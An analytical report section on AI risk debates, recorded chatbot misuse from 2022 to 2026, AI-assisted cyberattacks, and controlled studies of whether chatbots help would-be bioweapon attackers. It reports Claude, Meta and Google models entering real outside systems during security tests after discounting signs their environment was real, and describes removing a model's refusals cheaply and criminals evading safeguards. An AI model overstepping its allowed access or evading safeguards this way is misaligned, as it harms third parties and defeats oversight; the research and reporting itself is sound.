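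Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, looked for this pattern in company websites, prominent technologists' public statements and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identified talk of apocalypse as one of four building blocks of the excitement about chatbots. In February 2023, for example, Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and "scary" project in human history. Such a study can show that companies and journalists used this language, but not that it sold subscriptions or that the speakers didn't believe it. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated, implausible and opportunistic, so calling a warning hype in his sense assumes that it is all three.

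A related argument concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Suppose a government requires a licence for powerful models, and the testing costs $10 million. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on testing, while a start-up with $5 million could not afford the test at all. Lazar and colleagues warned that the rules proposed by industry leaders would "further cement their power", though they did not say which rules they meant. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fear of malicious users gives a company a perfect excuse for secrecy, and that OpenAI had used it to explain why it disclosed so little about GPT-4.

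*Nature*'s complaint that such talk weakens regulation is compatible with the complaint that it produces regulation if companies welcome rules for hypothetical future systems and resist rules for the products they sell now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender allege roughly this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they dismiss the companies' voluntary commitments of summer 2023 as "toothless". The companies' response to the two open letters is also consistent with this, since their leaders signed the one that contained no demands on them.

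Brauner and Chan (2023) had volunteered to help write the Statement on AI Risk and collect its signatures. In their reply, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies. This is a strong answer to the charge that the whole Statement was an industry ploy, but a weaker one to the charge that companies made use of sincere warnings. Gebru and colleagues had also already claimed that AI academics depend largely on Silicon Valley's money.

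Brauner and Chan also argued that present and future harms have common causes, including the difficulty of making AI systems do what their designers intend. They mention an American health system's algorithm meant to direct care to the neediest patients. It used past spending as a measure of need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. A more powerful system with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage. This argument works better for loss of control than for weaponised AI, because a chatbot that helps a poisoner is doing what its user intends. Their other common cause, companies releasing products with too little testing in a rush, applies to both.

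Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objected to judging warnings by the motives of those who give them. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. As a crude upper limit for acceptable risk from AI, he suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million. By that standard, people would have to be almost certain that AI is safe before dismissing the danger, and doubts about Sam Altman's sincerity cannot justify such certainty. Price's principle helps decide whether a danger deserves attention, but not how much of a summit should be spent on it. Price himself wanted work on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

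Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument premise by premise. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each of the four effects, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

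They found little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that more simply than fear does. Executives were prominent because they were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Biden's executive order and California's laws on deepfakes showed that politicians had kept working on present harms.

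AI companies' leaders warned mostly about systems that did not exist yet, which harms a company much less than admitting that its current product invents facts. The comparison with tobacco is therefore a weaker defence of the companies than it looks, although using extinction as a sales pitch does seem odd, since no cigarette maker advertised lung cancer.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction. The critics also need only one of the four effects to be real, since each could cause distraction on its own. Several of the counterexamples, including the Californian ones, date from 2024, after critics had been complaining for a year, and politicians may have attended to present harms partly because of those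 complaints. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Anyone who discounts a company's warnings because of its interests should be equally wary of his conclusion, but in both cases the argument still has to be answered.

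## What misuse and harm was recorded

Records from 2022 and 2023 show that AI was already harming people, as critics who called talk of catastrophe a distraction said. But hardly any of the documented harm came from chatbots used as weapons. Criminals and government hackers tried ChatGPT soon after its launch, mostly for routine work. No public record from those years describes an attacker who killed people or shut down an essential service with a chatbot's help. The record on hacking had changed greatly by late 2026.

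### Criminal forums and a police warning

The first evidence of misuse came from online forums where criminals trade tools and stolen data. Five weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three cases. One forum member posted a simple program for stealing files, which he said he had made with ChatGPT. Another posted a script that scrambles files and confirmed that OpenAI's technology had helped him finish it. A third explained how to use ChatGPT to build an online black market, but the code he shared only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

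Check Point, which sells security software, examined the first two programs and confirmed what they did, but it relied mainly on the posters' accounts of ChatGPT's part in writing them. It called the tools "pretty basic". The scrambling script would have needed repairs before anyone could use it as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Check Point reported no victims in any of the three cases.

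Check Point also wrote that many criminals using OpenAI's technology had no programming skills at all, but its own cases only partly support this. The man with the file-stealing program had already shared other hacking tools. The man with the scrambling script said it was his first script, but he was already selling access to hacked companies. ChatGPT may have helped an established criminal do something new, which would count as uplift, but it had not turned a harmless person into a criminal. Most of the "fraud" schemes Check Point found on other forums in early 2023 involved selling computer-generated art through ordinary online shops.

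Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned on 27 March that criminals could exploit ChatGPT. Its report *ChatGPT* (2023) drew on workshops where Europol specialists in cybercrime, terrorism and other fields explored how criminals could use the chatbot. They thought it could help with phishing, impersonation, propaganda and writing simple malicious programs, and they found many of its safeguards fairly easy to get around. When they repeated their checks on the newly released GPT-4, every criminal use they had identified still worked.

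The workshops listed things criminals might do and did not count actual crimes. Europol did state that criminals had quickly used ChatGPT to create malicious software, but its example was a December 2022 demonstration in which researchers at the security company Check Point got ChatGPT to produce the parts of an attack. Europol also wrote a longer version for police forces only, which may contain real cases.

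Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provided was freely available on the internet. It argued that the chatbot still helped beginners, because they could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps. The workshops had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much the chatbot helped.

### WormGPT and its imitators

In June 2023, a member of a hacking forum released WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that cost €100 a month and supposedly never refused a request. Sancho and Ciancaglini traced its history for the security company Trend Micro in *Hype vs. Reality*. WormGPT's author told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had trained it from GPT-J, a language model with public weights. He stopped selling it on 8 August and blamed bad publicity from too much media attention.

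Imitators appeared within weeks. One Telegram channel advertised FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and claimed more than 3,000 satisfied users. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that any of the four worked, so the trade may have harmed some of its own customers. They doubted that anyone could have developed four language models so quickly, and suspected that the products passed requests to ChatGPT or Bard through stolen accounts. The advertisements had disappeared by August. A forum user who had tried another product, the $10 Evil-GPT, said it seemed to need a key to OpenAI's service.

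Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that generative AI had not disrupted the criminal world as it had the technology industry. Criminals talked about ChatGPT a great deal, but mostly about how to get around its refusals. Those who used it did so to write code and text faster, much as other people did. One program for sending spam, for example, was advertised in April 2023 as having a ChatGPT feature. There was little interest in building new models, because ChatGPT already met most criminals' needs.

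Yet the same researchers concluded that AI had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal. Their observations don't establish this, because a lower bar should have produced more criminals or more attacks, and they counted neither. Their finding that there was more interest in AI than use of it is more credible, partly because a company that sells protection against cybercrime would have gained more from a more frightening finding.

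### Five groups linked to governments

The best evidence on hackers' use of chatbots in 2023 was published on 14 February 2024 and came from the hackers' OpenAI accounts rather than from boasts on forums. Microsoft had looked for AI use by hacking groups it already knew and shared its findings with OpenAI, which then closed accounts belonging to five government-linked groups (two Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean).

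According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated texts, found coding errors and did basic programming. Some also drafted text that was probably meant for phishing. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says the Iranian group asked for an email that appeared to come from an international development agency and another aimed at prominent feminists. It also says one of the Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine, and that the model refused when the group asked for help with code that might be malicious.

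Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had found no "significant attacks" using the models they monitored closely. Earlier red-teaming of GPT-4 with outside experts had led OpenAI to conclude that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. OpenAI considered the groups' behaviour consistent with that conclusion, but the closed accounts were not a second test of the models' capabilities.

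The investigation could easily have missed other misuse. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to governments, and described the five as a sample. The investigation started from known groups, which makes it hard to find new ones. Neither company could have seen a group running a model with public weights on its own computers.

News coverage made the findings sound more dramatic. Fortune ran an Associated Press story, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024), whose full headline ended with "generative AI in offensive cyberattacks". The headline is defensible, since these groups do carry out attacks, but few readers would have guessed that much of their AI use was translation and debugging. Both companies were selling the models, which gave them a reason to sound calm, but Microsoft was also using the announcement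 to promote an AI security product.

### Harm to identifiable people

The best-established cases of harm from this period had little to do with hackers. The table lists five well-known ones, starting with those most clearly linked to AI.

| Harm | AI system | What links the harm to AI | Deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain | Image software | A youth court's rulings | Yes |
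| Invented cases in a New York court filing | ChatGPT | The lawyer's sworn admission | No |
| Exposure of ChatGPT users' data | ChatGPT | OpenAI's own account | No |
| Suicide of a Belgian man | Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app | Saved messages and his widow's account | No |
| Fake kidnapping call to a mother in Arizona | Probably voice-cloning software | Her recognition of the voice | Yes |

In Almendralejo, Spain, schoolchildren used an app in 2023 to turn photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nudes, then shared them. A youth court gave 15 minors a year's probation in 2024. In New York, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a claim against the airline Avianca, then cited court decisions it had made up. In June 2023, a judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

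On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The leak was one of the reasons Italy blocked ChatGPT later that month. That spring, Samsung employees also pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. This sent company secrets to OpenAI's computers, but nobody has shown that a rival obtained them.

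The Belgian case is the most serious of the five and the hardest to judge. In March 2023, a widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that her husband, who had become extremely anxious about climate change, had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with the chatbot Eliza. She believed he would still be alive without it. The saved messages show that the conversations took place and that the chatbot's replies were disturbing, but not what he would have done without the conversations. Eliza, which was a different chatbot from ChatGPT, reportedly used GPT-J, the same public model that WormGPT's author said he had started from.

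Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told US senators in June 2023 that a caller had demanded a ransom while she heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing. The daughter was safe, and DeStefano did not pay. The call was a crime, but the use of AI was inferred from how the voice sounded. A frightened parent can mistake a stranger's crying for her child's, and criminals made such calls before voice cloning existed.

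None of these five cases involved an attacker using a chatbot. Some harms involved a chatbot but no attacker, while in other cases people were already using other kinds of AI to attack individuals, most often women and girls in the case of sexual deepfakes. The cases therefore support the critics who wanted more attention given to present harms, but they do little to support the fear of weaponised chatbots.

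### What the record leaves out

The misuse that chatbots were best suited to is also the hardest to trace. Anyone can discover an invented court case by looking it up, but the victim of a well-written phishing email can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Europol noted that software for detecting AI text had very low accuracy. The lack of confirmed chatbot fraud in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that such fraud was rare. The lack of a confirmed catastrophe is stronger evidence that none occurred, because people notice a mass poisoning or a long blackout, even if they don't immediately learn what part AI played in it.

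Security companies that look for misuse have expertise and access to criminal forums, but they are not neutral either, because they sell more when customers are worried. There is reason to check their conclusions against what they observed, as with Check Point's statement about unskilled criminals. Their work is still worth considering, since Trend Micro's sceptical findings show that commercial interest does not always determine what a company concludes.

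Incident databases have a different bias. The AI Incident Database, for which McGregor analysed Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot, relies heavily on press reports. If AI caused 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and journalists reported 2 per cent of them one year and 6 per cent the next, the database would add 20 incidents in the first year and 60 in the second, even though the number of incidents had not changed.

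Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which used this database, counted 123 incidents in 2023, about a third more than in 2022. The count grew much more slowly than coverage of AI, perhaps partly because the database groups articles about the same event into one incident. The increase still does not show that harm rose, since greater coverage may have led to more incidents being recorded. The count also does not measure severity, because a viral fake photograph and a death can each be one incident.

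### Fraud and hacking by late 2026

Criminals have since used AI for fraud, as people feared they would. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described a network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls. Switzerland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, found that attackers were systematically using AI to tailor their messages to each victim. According to the NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), around ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice convincingly, and software can swap faces within seconds. Sancho and Ciancaglini had thought the deepfake videos on sale to criminals in 2023 were too poor to fool a victim completely.

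Fraud has not necessarily increased as tools have improved. The Swiss agency received 27,128 voluntary reports of cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, most of them about fraud, and described the number as stable at a high level. Extending Swiss caller identification rules to foreign calls that fake a Swiss number also helped, and reports of fraudulent calls by people posing as public authorities then fell by more than 75 per cent.

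Hacking has changed more than fraud has. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign, probably by a government, in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every type of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this method. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

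One group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents altered the program until the software no longer recognised it. The group also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

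These attackers were doing far more with AI than the five groups of 2023, which had asked for translations and help with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the result as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". CyberScoop emphasises that AI had removed the skill advantage government hackers once had over lone criminals. Both can be right, because an old kind of attack becomes a bigger problem when many more people can carry it out.

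Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and said they were not typical. It judged how much AI had helped each operation from the operation's speed, scale and depth, without a comparison group, so its estimates are informed opinions. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to prepare attack tools, but this sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

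In November 2026, victims and government agencies began to confirm AI-assisted cyberattacks publicly. This makes the evidence much stronger because it no longer depends on an AI company's account of its own users. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the Commission had taken some services offline to contain an attack but had no evidence of a data breach.

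In *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), last updated in May, Switzerland's NCSC considered the scale of autonomous AI attacks unclear. On 24 November it announced the first confirmed attacks using AI agents on Swiss organisations. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five attacks, of which four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers, and two of those succeeded. The agency did not name the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

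The Hacker News also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, some of which had interrupted online services. Italy's incident response team had watched AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. Many of the weaknesses were familiar, such as default passwords. In a forecast to 2027, the British agency had expected AI tools to increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates.

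None of the Swiss attacks caused major disruption, so they fell short of catastrophic misuse. AI has helped attackers get into infrastructure companies, as people feared, but they have not shut down essential services on a large scale. The attacks confirm what people in 2023 predicted about future systems, but not what some of them believed about ChatGPT at the time. The OpenAI and Microsoft findings are still the best public evidence of how hackers used the 2023 models, and they suggest that the models gave hackers modest help.

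### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Some of the break-ins of 2026 happened during security tests rather than through misuse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during such tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

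Nobody running these tests wanted to attack those organisations, so the cases combine human error with something closer to loss of control. Counting them as weaponised AI would overstate how common deliberate misuse was. The distinction may have mattered less to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

### Propaganda and mass killing

People have used chatbots for propaganda, as Hinton and many others feared, but evidence that the propaganda changed many minds is scarce. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake expert institute that praised Russia and seemed to have reached relatively small audiences.

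Two months later, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) described two more ambitious operations. The Iranian one used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments attracted little attention. The Russian one produced fake leaked documents for Latin American audiences, and some of its false claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. It also employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seems to have been their own work.

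OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. This fits the argument that writing propaganda was never the hard part. But OpenAI sees only the accounts it detects. Its *Disrupting malicious AI uses* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. A company that sees only one stage cannot easily judge the effect of the whole campaign.

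The public record contains fewer physical attacks carried out with a chatbot's help. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He died, and several bystanders suffered minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The police did not establish that he needed the chatbot to carry out the attack.

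Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop conventional weapons, a danger that played little part in the 2023 debate about chatbots. It disclosed six cases, in China, Russia and Yemen, two of which involved only procurement or intelligence gathering. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group already had the hardware and the expertise to work on it, so the case is evidence that AI can speed up an existing weapons programme, not that a chatbot can give a novice the ability to kill.

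These records contain no biological or chemical attack made possible by a chatbot, the event people feared most in 2023. Anthropic's five biology cases come closest, but they are ambiguous. All five involved working scientists whose research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Several had hidden their location or the nature of their work, but Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm. One project concerned a strain of bird flu adapted to mammals. Anthropic judged that an older model had given that project limited help, mainly clerical work on data and study plans.

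Anthropic presented these cases as evidence that researchers tied to hostile states were evading its controls, not that a biological attack was imminent. It also said that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its newest models. If that is right, fears that the chatbots of 2023 would help trained scientists build biological weapons were at least two years early. Anthropic's statement does not address how much those chatbots could have helped a novice, which researchers tried to measure in controlled tests.

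## Tests of whether chatbots helped would-be attackers

Researchers tested whether chatbots could help someone carry out a biological attack by asking volunteers to play the attacker. In the main tests of the 2023 models, the volunteers wrote plans or answered questions but did not make anything.

A test can show how much a chatbot helps would-be attackers only if some volunteers work without one, because a chatbot that gives dangerous information adds little if a search engine gives the same information. The first two published tests had no such comparison group.

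### Two exercises at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and described in outline how someone might obtain them, though they missed an important obstacle for one of the four.

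Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make any virus likely to cause a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified it. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, and described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment. The chatbots' own contribution is unknown because no group worked with a search engine alone, and the participants could also search the web on their own devices and had already heard experts discuss biological risk.

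Two of the same researchers took part in a second exercise that October. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and one with its refusals removed. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic, and the researchers checked their conversations against a private list of the information needed to do so.

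No participant found everything on the list, though one came very close. The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version almost always tried to answer them. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Removing the refusals had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the model.

This is good evidence that developers cannot rely on refusals once they have published a model's weights. But it compares one chatbot with another, so it cannot show whether either was better than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues also reported that the altered model could guide a user to all the information in about half an hour if the user recognised and ignored its false answers. Beginners are least able to do that, and the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and references.

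### RAND's planning exercise

In January 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which tested whether chatbots helped people plan such attacks. Twelve teams of three researchers worked on four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each scenario had three teams. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

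Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower score reflects the fact that a plan with hopeless biology will fail however good the rest is.

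| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. If chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 64 per cent of the time (P = 0.64). The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan only to 4.3, a score the experts gave to plans with several flaws.

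A team's make-up seems to have mattered more than its tools. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with chatbots. Two of these knew little about biology or chatbots, and had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, made up of experienced chatbot users, had the highest score, 5.24, but it got its biology mainly from reading academic papers carefully. Its score may be too high, because the team finished late and its plan missed the experts' joint discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

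One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards on, and its results are weaker evidence about a model that doesn't refuse. It also tested only planning, not whether a chatbot would help someone carry out a plan in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology each answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse, while the others with GPT-4 used the standard one. Specialists marked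 the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Their answers were also more complete, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, though perhaps only because people who can copy from a chatbot write more. GPT-4 saved no time. The experts may have gained more because they knew more or because GPT-4 did not refuse their requests, but the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

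None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups), and a common correction for that many lowers the P value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI added that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the result would have been significant.

A difference is "not statistically significant" when chance could plausibly explain it, and in a small trial chance can explain quite large differences. With about 25 people in each group, OpenAI could detect only very large effects. RAND had four teams in its comparison group, so one unusually good or bad team could shift the average noticeably. Neither trial established whether chatbots helped attackers.

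The usual threshold also guards against reporting effects that do not exist, which is sensible for a new medicine. In a safety test, however, overlooking a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made this point too, though it also said nobody knew how large a gain in information would be dangerous. While running the trial, it found that a larger amount of dangerous material was already online than it had realised. Since biological terrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacles.

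RAND cited evidence that biological attacks are rare. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, 36 involved a biological weapon, and these killed an average of 0.25 people each. The attackers had no chatbots, but the figures suggest that published information has seldom been enough to carry out a deadly biological attack.

### The weaker evidence came first

Results from tests without a comparison group were published three to seven months before results from controlled tests. In a preliminary report on RAND's project, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) also said that AI could generate concerning text, but they left its practical effect to future research. Gopal and colleagues wrote that their own results "echo" that report. When RAND finished its comparison in January 2024, it found no significant difference between the groups.

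By then, President Biden had signed his executive order and the UK government had hosted the Bletchley summit, although its own paper had warned that the available studies did not control for web search.

Some reports of the controlled results were as overconfident as the earlier alarm. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, which Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought might overstate a study of planning alone. In its headline for *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon*, The Independent added that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen". But OpenAI had said that GPT-4 gave at most mild help, that the result was inconclusive, and that future systems might help malicious people considerably.

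### The dispute over marginal risk

A month after the controlled trials, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step procedure to the exercise with the altered Llama 2. They found that the exercise had identified a threat but had not assessed the existing risk or provided evidence that the model added to it. They argued that information about dangerous viruses was already on the internet and that getting it might not be the main obstacle, citing the RAND and OpenAI trials.

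Kapoor and colleagues' method does not always favour publishing a model's weights. When they tried it on two other dangers, they found little added risk from using public models to search for security weaknesses in software, but considerable risk from using them to make fake nude images. For the software finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. They also acknowledged that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

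Gopal and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They argued that a chatbot gathers and explains information, not that it provides information people could not get elsewhere. In their words, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) explains that, unlike a search engine, a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise a problem that the user did not know to ask about. The paper leaves open whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such subjects better than search engines did.

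The reply is sound in principle, because marginal risk includes the risk from people who would not otherwise have tried. But neither MIT exercise measured whether chatbots made anyone more likely to try, so the reply justifies looking for added risk but doesn't show that there is any. Kapoor and colleagues were right that the studies of 2023 had not shown an increase. There is still disagreement over whether a developer should release a model unless there is evidence of danger, or hold it back until there is evidence of safety.

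Another difficulty is what to compare a new model with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which summarises the debate, mentions two baselines, older technology and models whose weights are not public. A model with public weights might add much risk compared with older technology but none compared with those closed models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours measuring marginal risk but warns that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. It also treats absolute figures as essential, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

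*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that comparing each new model only with those already available can also hide a growing danger. If companies may release any model that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over existing models, fifteen models in a row could each meet that standard and together double the original risk.

Keeping a fixed baseline without AI would avoid this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating the harm that would occur without AI, then the harm that AI adds, and setting limits on expected harm, which is an event's probability multiplied by its severity. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it would add an average of 10 deaths a year. A trial with 100 volunteers could not detect such a small change, so these estimates depend heavily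 on judgement.

The disagreement has not much improved how models are tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm a public model might do, because later training by other people can weaken its safeguards.

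### Expert-level answers in 2025

Models soon became much better at answering questions about biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored about 22 per cent on average, partly because an answer counted only if it identified every correct statement in a list. The test shows that o3 could answer troubleshooting questions at an expert level, but it did not measure whether a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the reply.

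Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what beginners could do with such models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months. Some had chatbots and others had only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific and programming backgrounds, mostly did one longer computer task each, with or without chatbots. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

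Average accuracy was about 5 per cent without chatbots and over 17 per cent with them, or between three and four times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those by about four gives 4 to 19, or 17 per cent. On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1 per cent without chatbots and 27.7 per cent with them, above the experts' 22.2 per cent.

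This effect is large and probably not due to chance. But all the written answers came from ten people, so the size of the gain may depend on who they were. On many tests, the chatbots alone also did better than beginners using them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with chatbots showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

Chatbots gave no advantage in one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the key scientific paper for it, which may have removed the need for help finding sources. That would fit the idea that chatbots help beginners mainly by finding and explaining published work, but mistakes in the instructions and some refusals make this result less reliable than the others.

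### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots, including models released during the trial. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, though none involved a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

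Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The chatbot group had more successes at four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059), and people with chatbots finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

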